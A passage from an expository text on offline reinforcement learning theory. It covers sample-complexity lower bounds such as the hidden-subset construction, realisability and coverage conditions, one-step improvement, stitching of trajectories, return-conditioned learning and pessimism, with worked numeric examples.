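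With discounting and an infinite horizon, the same assumptions can leave a return undetermined however much data there is. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) shows this with only two states and one feature. State A leads to B without a reward, and B returns to itself with reward r at every step. A has feature γ and B has feature 1. The value of A is always γ times the value of B, so the class of all multiples θ of the feature contains the true value function whatever r is. The data consist only of the transition from A to B, repeated any number of times, so r is never observed.

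The dose example from the previous section also had one feature and one unknown coefficient, and there the records settled everything, because each one contained an observed reward. Here the learner has to use the Bellman equation at A, which with γ = 0.9 reads

0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × θ.

Every θ satisfies the equation. If r can be anything from 0 to 1, the value of B can be anything from 0 to 10. Amortila and colleagues give A a second action, which leads to a state C with its own unknown reward and feature. The learner must choose between two actions whose values the data don't restrict.

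Neither construction settles Chen and Jiang's conjecture. The special states and B are missing from the data, so C_π is infinite for policies that visit them. Both constructions assume feature coverage instead of the stronger condition. One could reasonably conclude that feature coverage is the wrong condition to require.

### A hidden subset

Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture with a problem that has two actions, which differ in effect only in the start state. There, action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward, and action 2 leads to one of a very large number of intermediate states.

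Foster and colleagues call a hidden subset of the intermediate states *planted*. Action 2 leads only to planted states, all equally likely. A planted state leads to X, which has reward 1, or to Y, which has reward 0. An unplanted state would lead to Z or Y, but no policy can reach one. The possible worlds fall into two families, each with one world for every choice of planted subset. The numbers below assume no discounting and that each final state gives its reward once.

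| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Return of action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Return of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Records from intermediate states that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Records from intermediate states that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
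| Records from intermediate states that lead to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Action 1 is correct in the first family and action 2 in the second. The learner only needs to find out whether planted states lead to X a quarter or half of the time.

An eighth of the records come from the start state, half from the intermediate states (planted and unplanted alike), and three eighths from W, X and Y. None come from Z, which no policy ever visits. Coverage is good. Any policy reaches a given intermediate state and takes a given action there with probability at most 4/N, where N is the number of intermediate states, because at least a quarter of them are planted. That state and action have probability 1/(4N) in the data, so the ratio is at most 16. The same limit holds at the start and final states, for every policy and at every step.

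The function class has two members, one for each family. Within each family, planted and unplanted states have the same value, 1/4 in the first (3/4 × 1/3) and 1/2 in the second, so the choice of subset never affects the Q-function. Actions make no difference after the start, so all policies also have the same Q-function. The class therefore satisfies the strongest of the three grades of realisability.

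The recorded rewards don't help the learner because they are the same in both families. The destinations of the intermediate states don't help either (see the last three rows of the table). A learner can make progress only when the same intermediate state appears more than once. If action 2 leads to a state in one record and another record starts from that state, the second record must describe a planted state. With a trillion intermediate states, repeats become likely only after on the order of a million records.

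Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, must fall short of the optimum by a constant fraction of the largest possible return in at least one of these worlds. The constant in the proof is small, so for a trillion states the result rules out success only with up to about 500 records. But the required number of samples grows with S, while the coverage constant stays at 16 and the class still has only two functions. Therefore, no sample size calculated only from coverage, the size of the class, the horizon and the desired accuracy can guarantee success.

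Foster and colleagues call the cause *over-coverage*, meaning that the data include states no policy reaches. If someone deleted the unplanted records, a hundred of the remaining ones would be enough to tell the two families apart, since about 25 would lead to X in one family and about 50 in the other. But nothing marks the unplanted records as irrelevant, so they obscure this difference. An online learner never sees them and can take action 2 a hundred times and count its rewards, however many states there are.

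In this construction, the data contain both actions equally often at the start state, so we can treat the behaviour policy as choosing between them there with equal probability. Its expected return is 5/16 in the first family and 7/16 in the second. Always taking action 1 does 1/16 better than this in one family and 1/16 worse in the other, and always taking action 2 does the reverse. A learner that can't tell the families apart therefore can't guarantee even the more modest goal of beating the behaviour policy, although every policy has good coverage.

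Completeness fails here. Applying the Bellman update of a second-family world to the first family's function gives 1/2 at planted states and 1/6 at unplanted ones. The result depends on which states are planted, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of planted states. With 100 intermediate states, of which 25 are planted, that is about 2.4 × 10²³ functions.

### Data that policies generate

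Data collected by following a policy can't contain unreachable states. For this case, Foster and colleagues prove another theorem by stacking many layers of the same construction. The unplanted states of one layer lead to the planted states of the next, and only the last layer leads to Z. Policies can now reach every state, but with L layers they reach Z with a probability of only about 2^(−L), so the data can almost entirely leave out Z and still cover every policy. The data also contain far more unplanted states than a policy would meet at that point, which mixes planted and unplanted states as before.

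The number of samples needed is at least, up to a constant, the smallest of

S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)),

where C is the coverage constant, which the theorem requires to be at least 64. At C = 64 the middle term is only 4, so the bound is weak there. It reaches a million at C = 640, provided the other two terms are larger.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, find even these data somewhat unnatural because they come only from the first two steps of each episode. Complete trajectories would also make the single-layer puzzle trivial, since each one that begins with action 2 passes through a planted state and then records what came next.

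They therefore studied datasets of complete trajectories from one behaviour policy, and proved that off-policy evaluation can still need a number of trajectories exponential in H, even though the function class again has two functions and the coverage constant grows only as H³.

The argument relies on the learner seeing each state at most once. If both functions in the class give two states the same values, the learner has no basis for treating them differently and can at best pool their records. Jia and colleagues define an *aggregated* coverage constant, the usual ratio computed in the pooled model. They prove that this constant determines how many samples evaluation needs in the worst case, with upper and lower bounds that differ mainly in how they depend on the accuracy.

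Pooling can make the constant very large. In the paper's example, each step has three underlying situations. The policy under evaluation always takes the first action, which leads from situation 1 to situation 2, then to situation 3, and keeps it there. The behaviour policy nearly always takes the other action, which stays in situation 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise drops to 3. The class can't separate situations 1 and 2, and situation 1 is far more common in the data, so in the pooled records the first action appears to stay within the pair almost every time. For H = 40, the pooled model gives the policy about a 2.6% chance of still being in the pair at the end, although it actually leaves for good after two steps. The behaviour policy has a probability of about 10⁻¹² of still being in the pair at the end. The ratio of these two probabilities is roughly 28 billion, whereas H³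 is 64,000.

To extend this from separate steps to whole trajectories, Jia and colleagues copy each step many times. In the copies, one action leaves the state unchanged and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data's distribution at that step. The behaviour policy picks each with equal probability, so with 21 copies the chance that it never redraws the state is about one in a million. By the next real step, the state is therefore almost independent of the trajectory's past, and the learner gains almost no more information from whole trajectories than from separate records.

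This result is about estimating a given policy's return. Jia and colleagues leave open whether it also holds for finding a good policy, which is necessary to outperform a dataset.

### Conditions that restore a guarantee

A method that needs no completeness appeared shortly before the first of these lower bounds. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, hold a tournament between candidate Q-functions. For each pair f and f′, the method

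1. rounds the values of both functions to a grid;
2. groups all state-action pairs on which the rounded f agrees with itself and the rounded f′ does too;
3. treats the groups as the rows of a table, estimates the Bellman update of f within that table, and records how far f is from the result.

It then chooses the function whose worst score against any opponent is lowest.

The grouping works because fitted Q-iteration, which diverged with θ, is stable on functions that are constant within each group. If one function in the pair is Q*, the table can also represent Q* up to rounding. Most pairs don't include Q*, and their scores may be meaningless. This does no harm because every wrong function is also paired with Q* and scores badly there, while Q* scores well in every pair.

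For this, Xie and Jiang need a stronger coverage condition than the one the hidden-subset problem meets with constant 16. For every state and action, including those no policy reaches, the probability of any next state must be at most a constant C times that state's share of the data. The hidden-subset data violate this condition because unplanted states lead to Z and the data contain no records from Z. The condition also restricts the environment. If transitions are deterministic, every possible next state must make up at least 1/C of the data, so there can be at most C such states. Large deterministic problems therefore fail the condition, although the double-sampling problem disappears in them.

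The tournament needs about C²·ln(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) records to come within a fraction ε of the maximum return. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹² records before multiplying by the factors for coverage and class size. It also compares every pair of functions, which is impractical for all the functions a neural network can represent. Xie and Jiang suggest using it to choose among a few candidates trained by other methods.

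Ordinary all-policy coverage can also be enough if the data consists of whole trajectories and every policy's value function is linear in the features. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, prove that about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories are then enough to come within ε of the optimum, regardless of the number of states. Their method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters, which leaves a problem in which the Bellman update of any function is linear in the features. Skipping requires knowing which state comes after the skipped stretch and how much reward the stretch earned, and whole trajectories contain this information but individual transitions don't.

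This result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, who assume only that the class contains the value function of the one policy under evaluation. Tkachuk and colleagues assume that the value function of every policy is linear, a much stronger assumption. They also leave open whether any algorithm can do the computation in a reasonable time.

Zanette, in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), keeps ordinary records and asks how badly completeness fails. His measure is

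β = the largest value, over functions f in the class, of ‖g − T^π f‖ / ‖f − T^π f‖,

where g is the function in the class closest to T^π f and ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over the data. It gives the share of a function's Bellman error that the class can't represent. A complete class has β = 0, and β never exceeds 1 because f itself is always available as g. For a finite class, Zanette bounds the error in a policy's estimated return by

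1/(1 − γ) · 1/(1 − β) · √( C·ln(|F|/δ) / n ).

Earlier bounds had an incompleteness term that did not shrink with more records. Here incompleteness only slows learning. At β = 0.7 the error is about 3.3 times as large as under completeness, so the learner needs about 11 times as many records to reach the same accuracy.

In the two-state example with values θ and 2θ, β is about 0.976, which multiplies the error bound by 42. Despite this large factor, θ = 0 is still the only solution, and a learner that minimises the corrected Bellman error finds it. Fitted Q-iteration diverges from that solution, and Zanette's bound applies to the algorithm only when it converges. If γ is 5/6 instead of 0.9, the update gives θ′ = θ, so every θ is a solution and β is exactly 1. Zanette places the known lower bounds at the β = 1 end of the range.

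### How far the worst case applies

Each of these lower bounds concerns the worst environment for a given algorithm, and as Jia and colleagues note, "not all MDPs are the worst-case." In the hidden-subset problem, a learner that always takes action 1 is optimal in every first-family world and wrong in every second-family one. The theorem doesn't identify which hospital or warehouse logs are difficult in this way.

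The hidden-subset problem is hard because the planted states share no trait that a learner could observe. If they shared a postcode, for example, a learner that knew to compare outcomes by postcode could estimate their chance of reaching X from a few hundred records. Real states usually have such traits, and images and patient records have many. Foster and colleagues mention methods that use this kind of knowledge through a second function class, which describes how often policies visit each state. Apart from this class, the methods need only realisability and coverage, but without prior knowledge the class may have to be enormous.

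Guarantees can also be far too pessimistic. If someone recorded complete trajectories in the hidden-subset problem, choosing the first action by coin flip and the later ones at random, C would be 4. With two features, three steps and a target accuracy of 0.1, the formula of Tkachuk and colleagues then gives about 900 million trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. About a hundred would be enough, because about half of them would show directly what action 2 earns.

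For ordinary problems, the bounds are more useful as a warning that a good fit to the data and broad coverage do not guarantee a good policy, because both functions in the hidden-subset class are equally consistent with the data. Bootstrapping is also unstable in practice. Jiang and Xie report that training commonly diverges in deep reinforcement learning.

None of this affects the van, as long as the learner ignores the ferry. The van problem has two states, each of which appears in 100 records. Its actions have deterministic outcomes, so there is no double-sampling problem, and the learner can use the class of all possible tables, which is complete.

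## How recombining recorded steps beats every recorded trajectory

A learner can do much better than any trajectory in its dataset if the data cover the right steps. Suppose a task has 100 stages, each with one action worth 1 and one worth 0, and a choice at one stage has no effect on the others. The dataset holds 1,000 trajectories from a behaviour policy that picks actions at random.

A trajectory's return is distributed like the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The best of 1,000 trajectories typically has a return of about 66, or 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect trajectory has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so no realistic dataset will contain one.

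With 1,000 recorded trajectories, each stage has about 500 records of each action, enough to make it clear which action is better. A learner that picks the better action at every stage gets a return of 100, twice the average and 34 more than the best recorded trajectory. Even ten trajectories would usually be enough, because there is a 91% chance that every stage has at least one record of the better action, although the best of the ten gets a return of only about 58.

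Coverage is excellent in this task, with C_π at most 2 for every policy, because each pair of stage and action makes up 1/200 of the records and no policy makes more than 1/100 of its decisions at any one pair. The binary tree also had a random behaviour policy, but there every wrong turn led to a different part of the tree. Here, all 2¹⁰⁰ action sequences pass through the same 100 states. Jiang and Xie give the same reason for why their one-state, two-action problem is easy.

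### One step of improvement

*One-step improvement* estimates the behaviour policy's Q-function, then updates the policy once by choosing the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues proposed it in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) as a simple alternative to methods that repeatedly evaluate and improve a policy.

If the Q-value estimate is exact, the new policy π, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, is never worse than the behaviour policy π_b. By the performance difference identity, a policy returns at least as much as π_b if it never takes an action with a negative advantage. The action with the highest Q-value can't have a negative advantage, because its Q-value is at least the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often π_b takes each action. The new policy does strictly better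 if it ever reaches a state where π_b sometimes takes an inferior action.

In the 100-stage task, the good action has an advantage of 0.5 at every stage, which adds up to a gain of 50.

The proof still works if the learner considers only recorded actions, because the weighted average of the Q-values includes only those actions. A policy limited to actions that π_b takes also can't reach a state that π_b never reaches. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that one-step methods never have to evaluate actions outside the data distribution.

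The assumption about the function class is modest too. If a single policy generated the data and the learner has whole trajectories, the behaviour policy's Q-function, Q^{π_b}(s,a), is the average of the returns that followed action a in state s. The learner can estimate it by ordinary regression on fixed targets, so the class only has to contain Q^{π_b} and doesn't have to satisfy Bellman completeness. In the 100-stage task, averaging whole returns finds the right action at all 100 stages about 99% of the time, despite the noise from later rewards.

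So realisability does help when the comparison is with the average return. The hardness proofs in the previous section don't contradict this, because they concern either single steps without the rest of their trajectories or evaluating a policy other than the one that produced the data.

Averaging whole returns can lead a learner to choose a worse route when the data come from several policies. In the van example, trips over the ring road always returned 4 and trips over the high street 6, because a different driver made each kind. A learner that averages these returns chooses the high street and earns 6. The Q-values in the van's table, 6 for the ring road and 4 for the high street, are for the coin-flip policy, which picks its route from the depot regardless of how it got there. To recover them, the learner has to use the Bellman equation. For the ring road, it adds the reward of 3 to the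 depot's average value over all trips, which is also 3. It then chooses the ring road and the tunnel and earns 8.

This brings back bootstrapping, but under much better conditions than in the two-state example that diverged, where half of the records started in A although a trip can visit A only once. If the records come from ten-step trips that start in A, only a tenth of them start there, and the same calculation gives θ′ = 0.92θ, so θ shrinks towards its true value of zero. Pooling data from several policies preserves such proportions. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) restates a classic result that the single policy learned by imitating pooled data visits each state as often as the mixture did.

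A neural network may be unable to take the best-rated action everywhere. Its policy can then look better on average over the recorded states and still do worse in the states it visits. For this case, Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a known lower bound:

J(π) − J(π_b) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · E_{s from π_b} [ g(s) − 2γ/(1 − γ) · g_max · D(s) ],

where g(s) is the average advantage of π's actions in s, g_max is the largest size of g in any state, and D(s) is the share of probability that π moves to different actions. With γ = 0.9, the factor before g_max is 18. If g(s) is 0.1 in every state, the bound guarantees a gain only when π changes less than 1/18 of its choices. The identity gives a gain of 1 in that case, however much π changes.

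### When one step is too few

In state A, the action "stop" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "go" gives no reward and leads to state M. In M, one action gives a reward of 3 and the other gives none, and the behaviour policy takes the first only a tenth of the time. "Go" therefore has a value of 0.3 under the behaviour policy, so one-step improvement chooses "stop".

If the behaviour policy picks "stop" and "go" equally often, its average return is 0.65. One-step improvement learns a policy that returns 1, which beats the average, as the proof guarantees. But one in twenty recorded trajectories returns 3. One-step improvement would choose "go" only if the behaviour policy took the good action in M more than a third of the time.

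Repeated dynamic programming solves the problem by using the best value at M in place of the average one. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the update for recorded actions as

(T_in Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ the largest Q(s′,a′) over the recorded actions a′ ].

Applying the update once to the behaviour policy's Q-function raises the value of "go" to 3. Repeated updates converge to the values of the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

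The extra rounds need stronger assumptions. Each round after the first evaluates a changed policy, whose Q-function and state visits can differ from those of the behaviour policy, and estimation errors accumulate across rounds. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this on a 15 × 15 grid, where one corner gives a reward of 1 and the states along two walls have noisy rewards that average −0.5. When the behaviour policy was 20% optimal and 80% random, one round did best, because later rounds moved the policy towards noisy states whose rewards the data happened to overstate. When the 20% came from the worst possible policy instead, several rounds did much better than one, because the data covered the noisy states well and the behaviour policy's Q-function contained less information about the distant rewarding corner.

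One step of policy improvement is often enough to reach an optimal policy. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) built complete tables for 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games and two other collections. In 104 of them, acting greedily on the Q-function of a uniformly random policy is optimal. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) covers versions of these tasks with some randomness added. More than half can be approximately solved this way, and many more can after a few rounds of value updates. Both results use true Q-functions, so they show how often one step would be enough for a learner with perfect estimates.

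In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) instead use "several steps" to mean moving the policy towards higher values in small stages, each anchored to the last, while the value estimate stays fixed. They prove that two stages can reach a policy that no single stage can. But if the fixed estimate is the behaviour policy's Q-function, "go" keeps its value of 0.3, and the policy doesn't reach the 3 after any number of stages.

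### Where trajectories have to meet

Stitching needs trajectories that pass through the same state, or through states that the model treats alike. The van learner can join the ring road to the tunnel because both drivers stop at the same depot. Suppose the state also included arrival time, and Driver A reached the depot at 9:02 and Driver B at 9:07. A table with a separate row for each time would contain only the bridge at 9:02 and only the tunnel at 9:07, so the ring road would be worth 4 again. A model that ignores arrival time would value the ring road at 8, which is right if the tunnel is open at 9:02. Nobody took the tunnel at that time, so the learner can't confirm this from the data.

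In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) argue that trajectories practically never cross outside small problems, so stitching in larger problems depends on how the network generalises. Their agents learned online to carry boxes across a grid, so the results are only indirect evidence about fixed datasets. In one test, the agents trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A method that bootstraps succeeded almost every time with one box and never with four. It often failed by leaving boxes in arrangements that never occurred in training.

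In another test, every state had appeared in the training data, and only the combination of start and goal was new. Most methods that learn from whole returns, without bootstrapping, also did well. Using a larger value network improved stitching more than the choice of whether to bootstrap did.

A learner can treat nearby actions alike too. Mao and colleagues let the maximum range over actions close to the recorded ones. If the network's values are right for those actions, the result is at least as good as the best policy limited to recorded actions. If they are wrong, the overestimate stays below

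λ · ε · K · γ/(1 − γ),

where λ is the weight on unrecorded actions, ε their distance from recorded ones, and K the fastest rate at which the estimate changes with the action. With λ = 0.25, ε = 0.1, K = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is about 0.23.

### Imitating trajectories with high returns

Return-conditioned methods do not use value functions. They train a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the return obtained over the rest of the trajectory. At test time, the user supplies a high target return and the model outputs the action it predicts for that return. The best-known example, the Decision Transformer, also takes the preceding states and actions as input.

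Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that such a method learns from unlimited data. For a target return g it is

π(a|s,g) = π_b(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s).

In the 100-stage task with a target of 66, this policy takes the good action at the first stage with probability 0.66, because 66% of trajectories with 66 good actions have one at any given stage. The target then falls by each reward earned, and the policy finishes with exactly 66. For a target of 100, the dataset has no trajectories to learn from. A network might learn that the probability equals the target divided by the number of stages left, extrapolate, and earn 100, but nothing in the data guarantees this.

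| Return in each example | 100 stages | Van | Stop or go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy's average | 50 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Best recorded trajectory | about 66 | 6 | 3 |
| Return conditioning, target set to the best recorded return | about 66 | 6 | 3 |
| One-step improvement, exact Q-values | 100 | 8 | 1 |
| Repeated dynamic programming | 100 | 8 | 3 |

The last two rows are restricted to recorded actions. Return conditioning matches the best recorded trajectory in all three examples, and therefore beats one-step improvement in "stop or go".

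It matches the best trajectory because nothing here depends on luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned policy falls short of its target by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where H is the number of steps, α is the probability that the behaviour policy achieves the target, and ε is the probability that a step departs from its usual outcome. The target also has to fall by each reward earned. With H = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the bound already allows a shortfall of 12.

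Luck can mislead the method whatever the target return. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1 or 0. The better one gives 1 with probability 0.9, and the behaviour policy takes it 10% of the time. The worse one gives 1 with probability 0.1, and the policy takes it 90% of the time. Each action then appears in half of the trajectories that return 1. With a target of 1, the method therefore picks each action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5, and a target of 0 does worse. Choosing the action with the higher average reward would give 0.9.

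Even without any luck, too little data can be a problem. In another of their examples, the first choice leads to one of two branches. Each success earns a reward of 1 in the better branch, where the behaviour policy succeeds only 10% of the time, and 0.5 in the worse branch, where it succeeds half the time. A return of 3 takes three successes in a row in the better branch (probability 0.001) or six in the worse (0.016), so a learner given a target of 3 takes the worse branch 94% of the time. Only targets above H/2 favour the better branch. With 20 steps, fewer than one trajectory in 20 billion has such a return, while dynamic programming needs only a reasonable number of records of each step.

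Ghugare and colleagues attribute the failure to stitch to a mismatch between training and use. In their five-state example, one policy's trajectories contain the step from state 2 to state 3, and another's contain the step from 3 to 4. No trajectory contains both 2 and 4, so a model conditioned on a goal state instead of a return never trains on getting from 2 to 4, even with infinite data.

Ghugare and colleagues tested stitching, or combining parts of different trajectories, on mazes where each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region and the test required crossing between regions. Neither ten times as much data nor more layers helped the Decision Transformer much. Replacing some goals in the training data with later states from other trajectories that passed close to the original goal did help, improving a simpler goal-conditioned network on five of six tasks. This works because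 it specifies which states the model should treat as meeting points, and it needs a sensible measure of distance between states. The researchers also found that most start and goal pairs in the standard maze benchmark occur together in its training data, so success there is weak evidence of stitching.

A method can also pass a stitching test by imitation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a return-conditioned network to steer a point around a wall, on some trajectories that left the start and others that reached the goal. It did almost as well as the value-based methods. When they added trajectories that left the start in the wrong direction, the network did no better than imitating the best trajectories. It had been following the most common behaviour until it reached states where the recorded trajectories led to the goal.

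Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, replace the single starting target with the best return recorded from each state onwards. In the 100-stage task with 1,000 trajectories, this raises the expected return from 66 to about 76. The gain grows during the task because the best recorded finish gets closer to perfect as fewer stages remain. The policy takes the good action with probability 0.66 at the first stage, about 0.8 with 25 stages left and nearly 1 in the last ten. The van still earns 6, because the best return recorded from the warehouse is Driver B's, and that route starts on the high street. Liu and colleagues prove that the method never does worse than the standard one when the targets are exact, and that a version which looks further ahead can reach the best policy within the data. In a maze where only 10% of trajectories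 showed the way to the goal, setting the target near the 95th percentile of recorded returns worked, but the 85th failed. When only 1% showed the way, the target needed to be at the 99th.

Other fixes put a value estimate back into the supervised method. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) does this for models that receive a goal state, by estimating and maximising the probability of reaching the goal. *QHyer* (2026) conditions a sequence model on Q-values. In its ant-robot maze example, the Decision Transformer went into the wrong corner, while the Q-conditioned model reached the goal by joining segments of trajectories collected by different policies.

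## Proofs that a learner can match the best policy its data cover

Stitching and one-step improvement both rely on value estimates for the actions the learner considers. A real dataset usually contains some actions thousands of times and others only a handful of times, so a learner that trusts every estimate equally will tend to pick actions whose few records happened to go well. The standard remedy is *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy with the highest guaranteed return given the uncertainty in the data. The learner is now compared with the best policy the data cover, which returns 8 in the van example.

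### Three actions and their error bars

Suppose there is one decision and three actions, each of which pays either 1 or 0.

| Action | Records | Average reward in the records | Range for the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| B | 100 | 0.68 | 0.53 to 0.83 |
| C | 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1 |

The ranges come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its true value. All three hold at once with probability at least 95%.

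A learner that picks the action with the highest observed average chooses C. But an action with a true average reward of 0.4 has about a 9% chance of succeeding at least four times in five tries, so a dataset with many rarely tried actions will probably contain a few that look good by luck. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the ranges and chooses A, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.55.

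If B is the best action, the learner loses at most 0.83 − 0.55 = 0.28 by choosing A. The loss relative to B can't exceed the distance between B's true average and the lower end of B's range, because the learner chooses another action over B only if that action's range has a higher lower end. The uncertainty about C doesn't affect this limit. With 1,000 records of B at the same average, the lower end of B's range would rise to 0.63 and the learner would switch to B.

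A pessimistic learner can still miss a good action. If C's true reward is 0.9, the learner gives up at least 0.25 by avoiding it. For an action with no records, the lower end is the lowest possible reward. If that is 0 for the van, the route over the ring road and the ferry has a guaranteed return of 3, compared with 8 for the ring road and the tunnel.

### From one decision to many

With several steps, one could estimate each policy's return and subtract an error bar. The error bar would have to depend on the coverage number C_π, and so on where π goes in the real environment, which the learner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie present a method by Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) that gives the same guarantee without knowing C_π. It starts with a class F of candidate Q-functions and a class Π of candidate policies, and treats each policy π as follows:

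1. Estimate the Bellman error of every function in F for π, using the variance correction that avoids the double-sampling problem.
2. Keep every function whose error is small enough to be consistent with the data.
3. Score π by the lowest return that any of the remaining functions gives it.

The learner then chooses the policy with the highest score.

To see why this works, write J_f(π) for the return that a function f gives to π. The cancellation that proved the performance difference identity also gives

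J_f(π) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ f − T^π f ],

where the average is over the states and actions that π visits. The true Q-function of π has no Bellman error, so with high probability it is among the remaining functions, and the score of π is no higher than J(π). This holds for every policy. The learned policy's return is therefore at least its own score, which is at least the score of any comparison policy π. It follows that J(π) − J(learned) is at most the amount by which the score of π underrates π.

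That amount depends on one function, the most pessimistic one that remained. Its Bellman error on the data is at most of order V_max · √(ln(|F|·|Π|/δ)/n), measured as a root mean square. On the states and actions that π visits, it can be at most √C_π times as large. Putting this into the formula gives, up to a constant,

J(π) − J(learned) ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π · ln(|F|·|Π|/δ) / n ).

A method without pessimism has the same bound with the largest C_π of all the candidate policies in place of the comparison policy's.

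The class F must contain the Q-function of every candidate policy, the strongest of the three grades of realisability. Bellman completeness is needed only for the comparison policy. Without it, the variance correction subtracts too much, so functions with large Bellman errors pass the test and lower the policy's score. For the other candidates, a score that is too low is harmless because it is still a valid lower bound.

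### Reading the bound when no good policy is covered

The bound holds for all comparison policies π at once, so the learner's guaranteed return is the maximum over π of J(π) minus the penalty for π. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, a million records, 1,000 candidate functions, 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.41 · √C_π, leaving out the constant.

| Comparison policy | Return | C_π | Penalty | Guaranteed return |
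|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 9 | infinite | infinite | none |
| Good, rare in the data | 8 | 100 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Fairly good, common in the data | 7 | 4 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Behaviour policy | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

The learner is guaranteed a return of at least 6.2 here, more than the behaviour policy's 5, although the data contain no information about the optimal policy. Comparing the learner with the policy that returns 8 gives a higher guarantee only after about 11 million records. If the data covered no policy better than the behaviour policy, the guarantee would be 4.6, slightly less than the behaviour policy's return.

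C_π can overstate the difficulty, because it ignores what the function class rules out. Jiang and Xie show that a smaller number can replace it, namely the largest value, over functions f in the class, of

(average of f − T^π f over π's visits)² / (average of (f − T^π f)² over the data).

In the earlier dose example, C_π was infinite for the untried action b. But every Bellman error there is proportional to the feature, which is 1 for a and 2 for b, so this ratio is 2²/1² = 4. The best policy the data cover therefore depends on both the function class and the records.

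### Never worse than a reference policy

A guarantee of at least 4.6 is not much use to a hospital whose doctors already achieve 5. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), whose method Jiang and Xie describe, instead apply pessimism to a policy's gain over a fixed *reference policy*. They score each policy by its lowest gain across all environments consistent with the data and choose the one with the highest score. The reference policy's gain over itself is zero in every environment, so the highest score is at least zero. If the real environment is among those considered, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference.

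Suppose the data leave two environments possible:

| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | Lowest return | Lowest gain over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Y | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary pessimism selects X, which earns 2 less than the reference in world 1. Pessimism about the gain selects Y, which beats the reference by 0.5 in both worlds. The reference's return can differ this much between the two worlds only if the records contain few cases where the reference was followed, as with a written protocol that the staff often ignored.

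The learner can also compete with other policies that the data cover, provided the data cover the reference too. They always do when the reference is the behaviour policy. In that case the method doesn't need a model of the environment, because the reversed form of the performance difference identity gives the gain over the behaviour policy as an average over recorded states. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic* (2022) takes this approach.

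"Never worse" does not mean "better", as the two-action example has already shown.

### Other assumptions that can replace completeness

Completeness is hard to check, and there are other ways to get by with coverage of one good policy.

The learner can model the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state. It keeps every model that explains the records almost as well as the best-fitting one, scores each policy by its worst return among these models, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Uehara and Sun (2021) showed that this works if the class of models contains the true one. A model can be used to calculate the return of any policy, so it links policies in a way that a value function does not. The bound doesn't contain |Π| either, because how well a model fits the records doesn't depend on the policy. However, one of the candidate models has to give the correct probabilities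 of the next state, which may be a whole camera image or patient chart. Jiang and Xie also note that practical model-based methods seldom use the maximum-likelihood loss in the theory.

Another option is to model the *density ratio* w^π(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a), the quantity whose largest value is C_π. Multiplying each record's Bellman gap by w^π makes the average over the data equal to the average over π's visits, which is what the formula for J_f(π) − J(π) needs. Since the learner doesn't know w^π, it takes a class of candidate weights W and picks the function f that minimises the largest value, over w in W, of

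| average over records of w(s,a) · ( f(s,a) − r − γ·f(s′,π) ) |.

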